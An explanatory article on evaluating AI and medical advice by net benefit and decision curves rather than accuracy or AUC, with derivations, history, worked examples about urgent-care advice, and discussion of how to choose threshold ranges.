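# Evaluating AI Advice by Net Benefit Across Decision Thresholds

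## What accuracy assumes about the cost of errors

Net benefit measures the good that a prediction or recommendation does, minus the harm from the needless actions it causes. Medical statisticians gave it its present form in 2006 to judge whether doctors should rely on a given test or risk model. A decision curve plots net benefit across the different weights people give to acting needlessly and failing to act when they should. Both apply to any adviser that recommends for or against an action, including an AI system. The most common alternative is accuracy, the share of recommendations that turn out to be right. Which measure suits an evaluation depends largely on how much an error harms the person who receives the advice.

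Suppose someone describes their abdominal pain to an AI system one evening, and the system can recommend going to urgent care now or waiting until morning. If the person has a condition that needs treatment that night, such as appendicitis, advice to go is a true positive. Advice to wait is a false negative, and the delay may allow an appendix to rupture. If the person has no such condition, advice to wait is a true negative. Advice to go is a false positive, and the person loses an evening, pays a fee and may have some discomfort from unnecessary tests.

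Prevalence is the share of cases in which the outcome, here an urgent condition, is present. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives each person in a group a 10% chance of an urgent condition, about one in ten of them has one. The threshold probability, t, is the lowest probability at which a given person would want to act.

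### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the condition is present. Let B be the benefit of going when it is present, meaning how much better off the person is than if they had waited. Let H be the harm of going when it is absent. A person who goes gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so going is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

The threshold is the probability at which the two sides are equal. Setting p = t and rearranging gives

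H / B = t / (1 − t).

The left-hand side is the harm-benefit ratio, w, which is the harm of one needless action divided by the benefit of one needed action. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out the same derivation for medical treatment and note that the ratio is typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. This derivation is useful in practice because a person who can state a threshold does not have to put separate numbers on B and H, since the threshold determines their ratio.

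| Threshold probability (t) | Harm-benefit ratio (w) | Needless visits worth accepting for one needed visit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19, or about 0.05 | 19 |
| 10% | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 9 |
| 20% | 1/4, or 0.25 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

The question is often easiest to ask in the form shown in the last column. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the example of a urologist who would biopsy at most ten men to find one high-grade prostate cancer. One cancer in ten biopsies corresponds to a threshold of 10%. The other nine biopsies are unnecessary, so the urologist is treating a delayed diagnosis as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A colleague willing to do 20 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 5%.

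A threshold also depends on how well the action works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a preventive drug that cuts the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. At a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug prevents one attack per 100 people and causes one side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk that justifies treatment. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would fall to 5%, even though the patients' values would be the same.

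The derivation assumes that all the consequences fit on one numerical scale and that the person cares about the average result over many such decisions. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson lists both as apparent limitations of the equivalent model in weather forecasting, and answers them by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much a person values each outcome. The derivation also assumes that the probability is right. If a system gives a probability of 10% to people whose true chance is 3%, a person with a 10% threshold who follows the rule will go too often.

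### Accuracy as the 50% case

Each false negative forgoes B and each false positive costs H. If B and H are rescaled so that they add up to 1, then H equals t and B equals 1 − t, and the average cost of a system's errors is

t × (false positives / cases) + (1 − t) × (false negatives / cases).

This quantity is the system's regret, its expected cost compared with perfect decisions. At t = 50% both errors have a weight of one half, so regret is half the error rate. Accuracy therefore equals 1 minus twice the regret at equal costs, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states. This holds whatever cutoff the system uses. If a developer lowered the cutoff to 10% to suit people who worry about missed emergencies, an evaluator who reported accuracy would still be scoring the system as if its users considered a wasted evening as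 bad as a missed appendicitis.

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask about abdominal pain, and 100 of them need urgent care. System A sends 60 of those 100 to urgent care, along with 30 people who don't need it. System B sends 90 of the 100, along with 130 people who don't need it. A is 93% accurate and B is 86% accurate. Telling everyone to wait would be more accurate than B, at 90%, even though it would miss all 100 people who need urgent care.

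For a person whose threshold is 10%, a needless visit is one ninth as bad as a missed emergency. A's 40 missed emergencies and 30 needless visits are therefore as bad as about 43 missed emergencies (40 + 30/9), while B's 10 missed emergencies and 130 needless visits are as bad as about 24 (10 + 130/9). B's advice is much better for this person. B catches 30 more emergencies than A but causes 100 more needless visits, so the two systems are equally good when a needless visit is 30/100 as bad as a missed emergency, which corresponds to a threshold of about 23%. Only people with higher thresholds should prefer A.

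Few people would set their threshold for suspected appendicitis at 50%, and the same is true of many other decisions. Flores and colleagues point out that weighting errors equally in criminal sentencing would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, where unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, equal weights amount to treating that condition as half as bad as death. Some patients may agree, but accuracy applies the same weights to all of them.

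### Why ranking measures do not supply the weights

Because accuracy depends on a cutoff, many evaluators report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. An ROC curve plots the share of positive cases that a system catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It measures how well the system ranks cases, but does not account for how harmful each kind of error is.

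AUC cannot detect poor calibration. Vickers and colleagues, in their 2019 guide, imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The ranking of patients does not change, so neither does the AUC. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk is 4% and would probably decline a biopsy he needs.

An ROC curve shows the available trade-offs between detection and false alarms, but finding the best cutoff also requires a threshold, t, that reflects the person's values. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the best operating point is where the slope of the curve equals [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [t / (1 − t)]. With a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 20%, the slope is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. Lowering the cutoff is then worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms among the well brings at least 2.25 extra points of detection among the sick.

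A common way around this is to pick the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate among positive cases minus the false alarm rate among negative ones. That choice suits a person whose threshold equals the prevalence. Rousson and Zumbrunn tested it on 4,658 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The Youden cutoff was 30.6%, close to the 30% death rate. As a person's threshold moved away from that figure, following the resulting yes-or-no test soon became worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

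A calibrated system's scores estimate how likely an outcome is, but they also determine how much each error counts in the system's AUC. Flores and colleagues credit the statistician David Hand with showing that, for calibrated scores, AUC can be rewritten as an average of regret over many thresholds. Those thresholds are the system's own scores. If a system gives most people a score near 2%, most of the weight falls on thresholds near 2%, whatever thresholds its users would choose.

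AUC is still useful for allocating a limited supply, such as intensive care beds, where staff must rank patients and the number of beds may vary. Advice about urgent care usually doesn't involve such ranking, since one person's visit seldom requires another to stay at home.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). But Finley's forecasts correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms, so anyone willing to take shelter at a tornado probability below 28% was better off with them than with no warnings.

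The philosopher C. S. Peirce joined the dispute later that year with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a paper in *Science*. He proposed the measure that statisticians now call the Youden index and gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, in which each true positive earns a profit and each false positive incurs a loss. Murphy describes this formula as quite possibly the first analytical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Dividing the average profit by the profit from one true positive gives net benefit.

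Peirce's formula took the profit and loss as given. The Swedish scientist Anders Ångström tied them to the probability at which a user should act, in papers on weather warnings from 1919 and 1922. Liljas and Murphy (1994) drew attention to these long-neglected papers in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*. In Ångström's model, protection costs C whether or not the bad weather arrives, and an unprotected user loses L if it does. The user should take protection when p, the probability of bad weather, is greater than C/L, so C/L is the threshold. Roulston and Smith apply this rule to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. The boy should raise the alarm when the chance of a wolf exceeds the villagers' cost of responding divided by the value of the sheep at risk. The harm of a needless action is C and the benefit of a needed one is L − C, so w is C/(L − C), which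 gives the same t as before.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied this reasoning to clinical medicine in 1975, with a threshold for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In 1980 they added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. Doctors should treat above the upper threshold, test between the two, and not treat below the lower one.

In all of this work, the threshold follows from the costs or values. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) instead inferred how a patient weighs the two errors from the threshold at which that patient would opt for treatment, then used that weight to score a model. Because the threshold varies between patients, they plotted the score across a range of thresholds. They first applied the method to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

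### What researchers report

Machine learning researchers have mostly used accuracy and AUC. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, record whether each paper involved a binary classifier and which measures it reported. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reviewed the papers Haiku had identified, and the researchers checked a few by hand.

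Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC. Proper scoring rules, which grade the stated probabilities themselves, appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably sound, since the hand checks found good agreement on both. The figure for scoring rules is less certain. Haiku was instructed to look for the Brier score (a common scoring rule) and net benefit, but the list of names allowed in its final summary included neither. It may have recorded some uses of the Brier score as mean squared error, which is the same calculation, and missed others. The survey gives no frequency for net benefit. Flores and colleagues also argue that most of these papers concern independent decisions, for which AUC is poorly suited. Sonnet's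 reading supported this claim, but they left that result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is popular partly out of habit and partly for practical reasons. An evaluator can compute it without asking anyone about their values, and a reader can understand it without training. Two laboratories that run the same test cases can compare their results directly. A threshold, by contrast, is one more choice people can dispute, and a developer could pick one that makes its own product look better.

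Accuracy also ranks two systems correctly for everybody when one makes both fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the other on the same cases. Both terms in the cost formula are then smaller, so that system's errors cost less at every threshold between 0% and 100%. People who disagree completely about the value of an evening and the danger of a ruptured appendix should still choose the same system.

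An accuracy figure does not show whether this condition holds. System A's lead of seven percentage points over System B no longer looks decisive once the two kinds of error are shown separately. A developer adjusting a single system cannot count on the condition either, because a lower cutoff can reduce missed emergencies only by sending more people to urgent care, and some of them will usually be well. Evaluators who report accuracy should therefore also publish the counts of false positives and false negatives, which they already have, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error.

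## Calculating net benefit and reading a decision curve

Once an evaluator has counted a system's true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) among n cases, the only other thing needed to calculate net benefit is a threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − w × FP/n, where w = t/(1 − t).

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assesses 32 performance measures. It recommends AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities and a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve. Accuracy is not among its recommendations. At most thresholds, a model with the wrong probabilities can have a higher expected accuracy than one with the right probabilities. But no model can have a higher expected net benefit than the true probabilities, as *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and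 Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) notes.

### From probabilities to a curve

Vickers and colleagues published an algorithm in 2016 for models that output probabilities. With one step added at the start, it runs as follows:

1. Name the outcome, and the action that a positive result would lead to.
2. Choose a threshold, t. Count everyone with a score of t or higher as told to act, and everyone else as told not to act.
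3. Count the true positives and false positives.
4. Calculate net benefit, using the same t to set w.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other thresholds that people might reasonably hold.
6. Do the same for act-on-all and act-on-none, and plot every result against t.

The first step matters because the same scores can inform several decisions. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons at a cancer centre can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, while doctors elsewhere can use it to decide whom to refer there. A needless referral does less harm than needless advanced surgery, so the two decisions need different thresholds.

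Some studies don't specify the clinical action. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* predicts a chemical change to a gene in brain tumours, and its decision curve is for "whatever clinical action would be taken" after a positive prediction. Nobody can judge whether 20% is a sensible threshold without knowing the action. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't connected to real harms and benefits.

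The calculation uses the threshold twice, as the cutoff for the scores and to set w. Each point on the curve therefore applies to people who use that threshold to decide when to act on the system's scores and who weigh the two kinds of error according to w. An evaluator can get a language model's scores by asking it for a probability separately from its advice, as *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) did for emergency triage.

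Those probabilities may need correcting first. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), a paper on medical reasoning with language models, compares three models on eight diseases, where a positive result means referral for a follow-up review. The raw probabilities had worse Brier scores than giving every patient the prevalence. After recalibration on separate data, all three models had a higher net benefit than reviewing every patient, at every threshold tested. That result applies only to systems recalibrated the same way before use. The thresholds are also questionable because the paper places them below, near and above the average prevalence, which has no bearing on how harmful a needless review is.

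### A worked example

Suppose again that 1,000 people ask about abdominal pain and 100 of them need urgent care, but the system now gives each person a probability of needing it. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold (t) | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 | Act-on-all, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 500 | 68.7 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 77 | 268 | 47.2 | 0 |
| 20% | 51 | 114 | 22.5 | −125 |
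| 40% | 22 | 28 | 3.3 | −500 |

At a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9. Subtracting 268/9, or 29.8, for the needless visits from the 77 needed ones leaves a net benefit of 47.2. Act-on-all sends all 1,000 people to urgent care, which gives 100 true positives and 900 false positives, so its net benefit is 100 − 900/9, or zero. Act-on-none produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is zero at every threshold.

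The system beats both defaults at all four thresholds. At 5%, the better default is act-on-all, and the system leads it by 16.1 per 1,000. At 20% and 40%, the better default is act-on-none, and the system leads it by 22.5 and 3.3 per 1,000. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) shows that the lines for the two defaults always cross where the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 10% here, so a system has to beat act-on-all below the prevalence and act-on-none above it.

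A reader finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and compares the heights of the lines there. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) reports a typical result for an AI system that looks for a heart valve defect in ultrasound scans. The system has a higher net benefit than act-on-all at thresholds above about 23%, and a slightly lower one below that. A doctor who would act on a 10% chance of the defect would therefore gain nothing from using the system in the group of patients studied, where the defect is common.

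Using a decision curve to find the threshold where the system looks best is a mistake. An evaluator can draw the curve from only predicted risks and outcomes, and those data contain no information about how much the action helps or harms anyone. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) nevertheless reports an "optimum" near a threshold of 50% and concludes that its model offers the greatest clinical advantage there. Kerr and colleagues had warned against this kind of reading ten years earlier.

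In the example above, net benefit is highest at 5%, but this is no reason for someone with a threshold of 40% to start acting at 5%. They consider a needless visit two thirds as bad as a missed emergency, so advice based on a 5% cutoff would give them a net benefit of 95 − 500 × 2/3, or −238 per 1,000, far worse than ignoring the system.

### What the units mean

Net benefit is the number of true positives per case after subtracting the harm of false positives. For a person with a threshold of 10%, the system's net benefit of 47.2 per 1,000 cases is about as good as sending 47 people who need urgent care and nobody else. Catching one more emergency while causing nine more needless visits would leave this figure unchanged, although the system would send ten more people to urgent care. The counts of true and false positives should therefore appear next to the curve.

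Dividing a difference in net benefit by w converts it into needless actions avoided. The glioma paper gives the formula for a comparison with act-on-all, per 100 patients:

needless actions avoided = (net benefit of model − net benefit of act-on-all) × (1 − t)/t × 100.

At a threshold of 10%, the example system avoids the equivalent of 47.2 × 9, or 425, needless visits per 1,000 people. Compared with sending everybody, it actually spares 632 people a needless visit, but it misses 23 emergencies. Each missed emergency counts as nine needless visits, or 207 in total, and 632 minus 207 is 425. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues recommend this form when the usual practice is to act on everybody. They describe such a figure as equivalent to avoiding that many biopsies without missing any high-grade cancers. A reader who overlooks the word "equivalent" could think that the model misses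 nobody.

Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide net benefit by the prevalence, which is the highest value net benefit can reach. At a threshold of 10%, the example system then scores 47%, which is as good as sending 47% of the people who need urgent care and nobody else. This gives readers some sense of what counts as a large value, but the result no longer shows how many people are involved.

Any gain in net benefit is worth having in principle, but a system may require an unpleasant or expensive test. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 scans, the harm of testing is 1/30, or 33 per 1,000, and the evaluator subtracts it from the model's net benefit at every threshold. If the abdominal pain system needed a scan this burdensome, its net benefit at a threshold of 5%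 would fall to 35.4, below the 52.6 from sending everybody. At 20% and 40% it would be negative. Of the four thresholds, the system would be worth using only at 10%, where its net benefit would be 13.9.

### Two rules for comparing advice with the defaults

Hoessly's note restates both comparisons in terms of how common the outcome is in each group. Let s be the share of people told to act, r the event rate among them, and q the event rate among everyone else. The true positives are then s × r of all cases and the false positives are s × (1 − r). Putting these into the formula gives

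net benefit = s × r − [t/(1 − t)] × s × (1 − r) = [s/(1 − t)] × (r − t).

Since s and 1 − t are both positive, net benefit is above zero exactly when r is greater than t. **Advice beats act-on-none when the event rate among people told to act is above the threshold.**

Compared with act-on-all, the advice loses the true positives among the people told not to act, which are its false negatives (FN). It also avoids the false positives among them, which are its true negatives (TN). The difference in net benefit is therefore w × TN/n − FN/n. The false negatives are (1 − s) × q of all cases and the true negatives are (1 − s) × (1 − q), so

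net benefit − net benefit of act-on-all = [(1 − s)/(1 − t)] × (t − q).

**Advice has a higher net benefit than act-on-all when the event rate among people told not to act is below the threshold.** Both results follow algebraically from the observed counts, so they hold in any dataset where the advice tells at least one person to act and at least one person not to.

| Threshold (t) | Event rate among those told to act (r) | Event rate among those told not to act (q) |
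|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 30.9% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 8.2% |

The second rule explains why a marker that catches most cancers can still have a lower net benefit than biopsying everyone. In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues imagine a blood marker for high-grade prostate cancer in 100 men, 25 of whom have it. The marker is positive in 72 men and catches 22 of the 25 cancers, while sparing 25 healthy men a biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 16.7 per 100 men for biopsying everyone and 16.4 for using the marker. Three of the 28 men with a negative result have cancer, a rate of 10.7%, so a urologist who would biopsy at 10% should biopsy them too. A urologist with a threshold above 10.7% should use the marker.

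The event rate among people told to act, r, is also called the positive predictive value. Hoessly suggests plotting it against the threshold, next to the decision curve, with a diagonal line showing where the event rate equals the threshold. This helps most at high thresholds, where net benefit is often too close to zero to read. At a 40% threshold, the example system's net benefit of 3.3 per 1,000 would barely show on a decision curve, but its event rate of 44% is visibly above the diagonal.

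That 44% comes from only 50 people, 22 of whom needed urgent care. If 20 had needed it, the rate would have been 40% and the net benefit zero. Hoessly recommends adding confidence bands for this reason. Vickers and colleagues are less keen. They compare the decision to choosing between two bus routes home, where a traveller should take the route with the shorter average time even if the difference is not statistically significant. This is sound advice for someone who must choose today, but an evaluator who could collect more cases first needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. Vickers and colleagues accept that use of confidence intervals.

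When a poorly calibrated system overestimates risk, it adds low-risk people to the group told to act. The event rate in that group can then fall below the threshold, most likely at high thresholds. When the system underestimates risk, it leaves high-risk people in the group told not to act, and at low thresholds it can become worse than acting on everybody.

Good calibration protects against both problems on average, but not for every group of people. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men and 50 women and a threshold of 50%:

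| Group | Predicted risk | People | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

Across all 100 people, the predictions are exactly right, since 80% of those scored 80% have the outcome, as do 20% of those scored 20%. The model also does better than both defaults, with an expected net benefit of 30 per 100. But the men it selects for action have a risk of only 40%, and the women it passes over have a risk of 60%. Acting on every woman and no man would give a net benefit of 34 per 100. A single decision curve for the whole population would not show this.

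### Counting the people told not to act

The usual formula credits a system for its true positives and ignores its true negatives. Rousson and Zumbrunn see no reason to consider only the people who receive treatment, and define a net benefit for the untreated:

net benefit for the untreated = TN/n − (1/w) × FN/n.

Its unit is true negatives per case. Act-on-all now scores zero, and a perfect model scores 1 minus the prevalence. At a threshold of 10%, the example system scores 632 − 9 × 23, or 425 per 1,000. This is the same quantity as the number of needless visits avoided.

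The two versions always rank systems in the same order, but the gaps between them can look very different. Rousson and Zumbrunn compare a test that is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people with one that is right for 99% of each, in a population where half the people are sick. At a threshold of 5%, the better test leads by 47 per 1,000 on the usual measure and by 900 per 1,000 on the measure for the untreated. They worry that a clinician who saw only the first figure would dismiss the better test as a small improvement. But at this threshold one true positive is worth 19 needless treatments, and 47.4 × 19 is about 900, so the two figures describe the same improvement. Stating the unit next to the number should prevent most of the confusion.

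Rousson and Zumbrunn add the two measures together into an overall net benefit. Its maximum is always 1, and it stays the same if an analyst swaps the labels "event" and "no event". At a threshold of 50%, it is the share of correct classifications minus the share of incorrect ones, so a value of 0.2 means that 60% were right and 40% were wrong. They acknowledge that it is harder to interpret at other thresholds. The example system's overall net benefit at 10% is 472 per 1,000, the sum of 47 true positives and 425 true negatives. A person with that threshold considers one true positive worth nine true negatives, so the total has no obvious meaning. For most readers, the usual measure is clearer when the normal practice is to do nothing, and needless actions avoided is clearer when the normal practice is to act on everybody.

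### Cost curves

Computer scientists developed a similar plot, the cost curve, which shows the losses from errors instead of the benefit from correct decisions. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare decision curves with a type of cost curve called the Brier curve. It has the same horizontal axis, t, and its height is

Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n],

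which is twice the regret defined earlier. A loss of zero means perfect decisions, whereas a net benefit of zero means doing no better than act-on-none. Millard and colleagues suggest that perfection is the more natural comparison when a system automates work that people already do well, such as screening research articles for a systematic review. For advice about whether to act, the defaults are usually real alternatives, and either plot can include them.

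Net benefit and Brier loss are linked by a simple formula:

net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss / [2 × (1 − t)].

The example system has a Brier loss of 95 per 1,000 at a threshold of 10%. Dividing this loss by 1.8 gives 52.8, and subtracting that from 100 gives a net benefit of 47.2. At any single threshold, the system with the lower loss has the higher net benefit, so the two plots lead to the same choice.

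For each t, the original type of cost curve uses whichever cutoff would have produced the smallest loss in the test data, so it tends to be optimistic. The Brier curve uses t itself as the cutoff, as a decision curve does. The gap between the two cost curves shows how much a system loses through poor calibration, and Millard and colleagues propose adding an equivalent line to decision curves. Suppose the example system gave everyone half the correct probability. A person with a threshold of 10% would then get the advice meant for people with a threshold of 20%, which catches 51 emergencies with 114 needless visits. Their net benefit would be 38.3 per 1,000 instead of 47.2, and recalibration alone could recover the difference.

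Decision curves and Brier curves can favour different systems when someone compares gaps at different thresholds. Suppose System X leads by 10 per 1,000 in net benefit at a threshold of 5%, and System Y leads by 12 per 1,000 at a threshold of 40%. If equal numbers of people hold each threshold, adding up net benefit favours Y. But in Brier loss, X leads by 19 per 1,000 and Y by 14.4, so adding up losses favours X.

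The disagreement comes from different assumptions about why thresholds vary. Net benefit gives a missed case the same weight at every threshold and changes only the weight of a needless action. Brier loss keeps the sum of the two weights constant, so a missed case counts for less as the threshold rises.

Neither assumption holds in general. Millard and colleagues consider doctors who prescribe two fracture-prevention drugs, one more effective and more expensive, at different levels of risk. The net benefit assumption fits only if the extra cost exactly offsets the extra effectiveness. In prostate screening, older men may have higher thresholds because they have fewer years of life to gain and face more complications. This is closer to the Brier assumption, but matches it only if the two changes are equally large. If one system is better at every relevant threshold, the choice of plot makes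 no difference. If the curves cross, an evaluator needs to know why people's thresholds differ before weighing a gain at one threshold against a loss at another.

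## Choosing the range of thresholds when users disagree

An evaluator must choose which thresholds to include before drawing a decision curve. How much the evaluator can conclude from the curve depends on why the right threshold is in doubt.

When advice is for one person whose threshold is unknown, there is no need to ask for it if the same system has the highest net benefit at every threshold they might plausibly hold. If two systems' curves cross within that range, it helps to ask which side of the crossing point the person's threshold is on. In the earlier example about abdominal pain, Systems A and B had the same net benefit at a threshold of about 23%, so it is enough to ask whether the person would go to urgent care at a lower probability than that.

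More often, a system serves many people with different thresholds. The curve then shows which of them would gain from the advice, but not how many, because the test data don't record their preferences. Vickers and colleagues say in their 2019 guide that when the best option depends on the threshold, the usual conclusion is that the model has unproven benefit, or that it is useful only where people's preferences fall within a specific range.

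People may also disagree about which threshold a shared policy should use. A telephone triage service, for instance, might have to use one cutoff for all its callers. A standard decision curve describes the case where each person gets advice based on their own threshold. It doesn't describe a shared policy, where all callers get advice based on the same cutoff but each still weighs the two errors in their own way. The table shows the effect of a shared policy on the 1,000 people with abdominal pain from the previous section.

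| Shared cutoff | Net benefit per 1,000 for a person with t = 5% | For a person with t = 10% | For a person with t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.7 | 39.4 | −30.0 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 47.2 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 45.0 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Better default, with no system | 52.6 | 0 | 0 |

The decision curve shows only the diagonal values, from 68.7 to 22.5. With a shared cutoff of 5%, a caller whose threshold is 20% would do better to ignore the system. If the cutoff is 20%, a caller whose threshold is 5% would prefer the service to send everybody to urgent care. Of these three cutoffs, only 10% leaves all three callers better off than their preferred default. It is an attractive compromise, but the calculation doesn't determine how much weight to give one caller's fear of a missed emergency against another's dislike of needless visits.

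### Finding the ends of the range

In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues argue that an investigator needs only an idea of which thresholds make sense, not the correct one. Their example is the urologist described earlier, who has a threshold of 10% and is planning a study of prostate biopsy. Some colleagues might biopsy at 6% or 7%. The urologist reasons that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because that is roughly the rate of high-grade cancer among all 70-year-old men, and doctors don't biopsy every man that age. Biopsy also causes an infection in about 4% of men, and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. Older men and men who dislike medical procedures might want a risk of 15% before having a biopsy, but few would refuse one at 20%. The study therefore uses a range of 5% to 20%.

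This reasoning is quick and mostly persuasive, but the lower limit involves a value judgement. Comparing the risk of cancer with the risk of infection makes sense if an infection is about as bad as a delayed diagnosis. A man who considered an infection half as bad would set the lower limit at 2% by the same argument. Evaluators should publish each limit with the reason for it, so that readers can spot such assumptions.

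Some studies base one limit of the range on how common the outcome is. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* (2026) uses thresholds of 5% to 20% for extra monitoring or medication after a tonsillectomy. The lower limit is above the typical bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%, and the upper limit is below the risk at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. Only the upper limit concerns values, so the range can leave out thresholds a doctor could reasonably choose, such as 2% if the extra monitoring were cheap and harmless.

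A range based entirely on prevalence can imply trade-offs that few people who run a screening programme would accept. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (2026) uses the observed prevalence of about 67.5%, plus or minus 20 percentage points. A threshold at the centre of that range implies that a needless follow-up is about twice as bad as a missed case of cognitive impairment, and a threshold at the top implies that it is seven times as bad.

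An evaluator can also ask users or clinicians directly how many needless actions they would accept for one needed action, or how much they would regret each kind of error. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, an interviewer asks a doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to provide necessary treatment, and then how much they would regret providing unnecessary treatment. Dividing the second rating by the first gives w. If a doctor answered 70 and 10, w would be 1/7 and the threshold 12.5%.

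Evaluators can also infer thresholds from what people do. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, inferred thresholds from doctors' treatment recommendations because doctors are poor at estimating the probabilities that direct questions require. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* derives thresholds from clinicians' responses to written cases. On average, clinicians began testing for influenza at a probability of 23.7% and treating without a test at 62.8%. After they learned the result of a home test, the averages were fairly similar, at 26.3% and 59.4%. These averages don't show how much individual clinicians disagreed.

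### How much thresholds vary

Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, compared several methods of setting the risk threshold for giving hospital patients heparin. A daily injection prevents about 37% of blood clots but can cause bleeding. Guidelines recommend the drug only for patients at high risk of clots but don't specify what probability counts as high. The researchers surveyed 214 doctors in one US hospital system and applied each candidate threshold to 41,036 patients.

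| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Patients above it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis, counting only health effects | 0.3% | 75% |
| Youden index of a risk model | 0.52% | 31% |
| Typical risk of patients who just qualify on a points score | 0.52% | 31% |
| Doctors' prescribing | 0.55% | 29% |
| Decision analysis that also counts costs | 1.0% | 7% |
| Doctors' survey answers | 5% to 5.4% | under 0.5% |

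The doctors gave their thresholds in two ways. First, they chose the probability that they would call high-risk. Their answers ranged from 1% to 10%, with a median of 5%. Second, they said how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/(50 × 0.37), or 5.4%. The two medians were close, but the correlation between a doctor's two answers was −0.05, so one answer did not help to predict the other.

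The questions may be part of the problem. The slider for the first question didn't allow answers above 10%, and the median answer fell exactly in the middle of the slider. Some answers to the second question were impossible to satisfy. A doctor who would treat only one patient per clot prevented would need a drug that always works and a patient who is certain to have a clot without it.

Mittman and colleagues favour a threshold of around 0.5% because three of their methods gave 0.52% to 0.55%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the methods, the Youden index and the typical risk of patients with a given score, take no account of anybody's values. The third is based on the prescribing of doctors whose risk calculator labelled patients as high-risk above 0.75%, which probably influenced them. Doctors who did not use the calculator gave the drug to 76% of their patients,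 which suggests a threshold near 0.3%.

Patients' thresholds can be much lower than professionals expect. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, people read descriptions of symptoms and chose whether to have a test for cancer. At a 1% risk of cancer, 87% chose the test, and at 10%, 89% did. These figures compare groups, because different people saw different risks first, but they suggest that most people's thresholds were below 1% and about a tenth were above 10%. A decision curve drawn from 1% to 10% would therefore include hardly any of their thresholds. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be less keen when they have to prepare for an actual colonoscopy.

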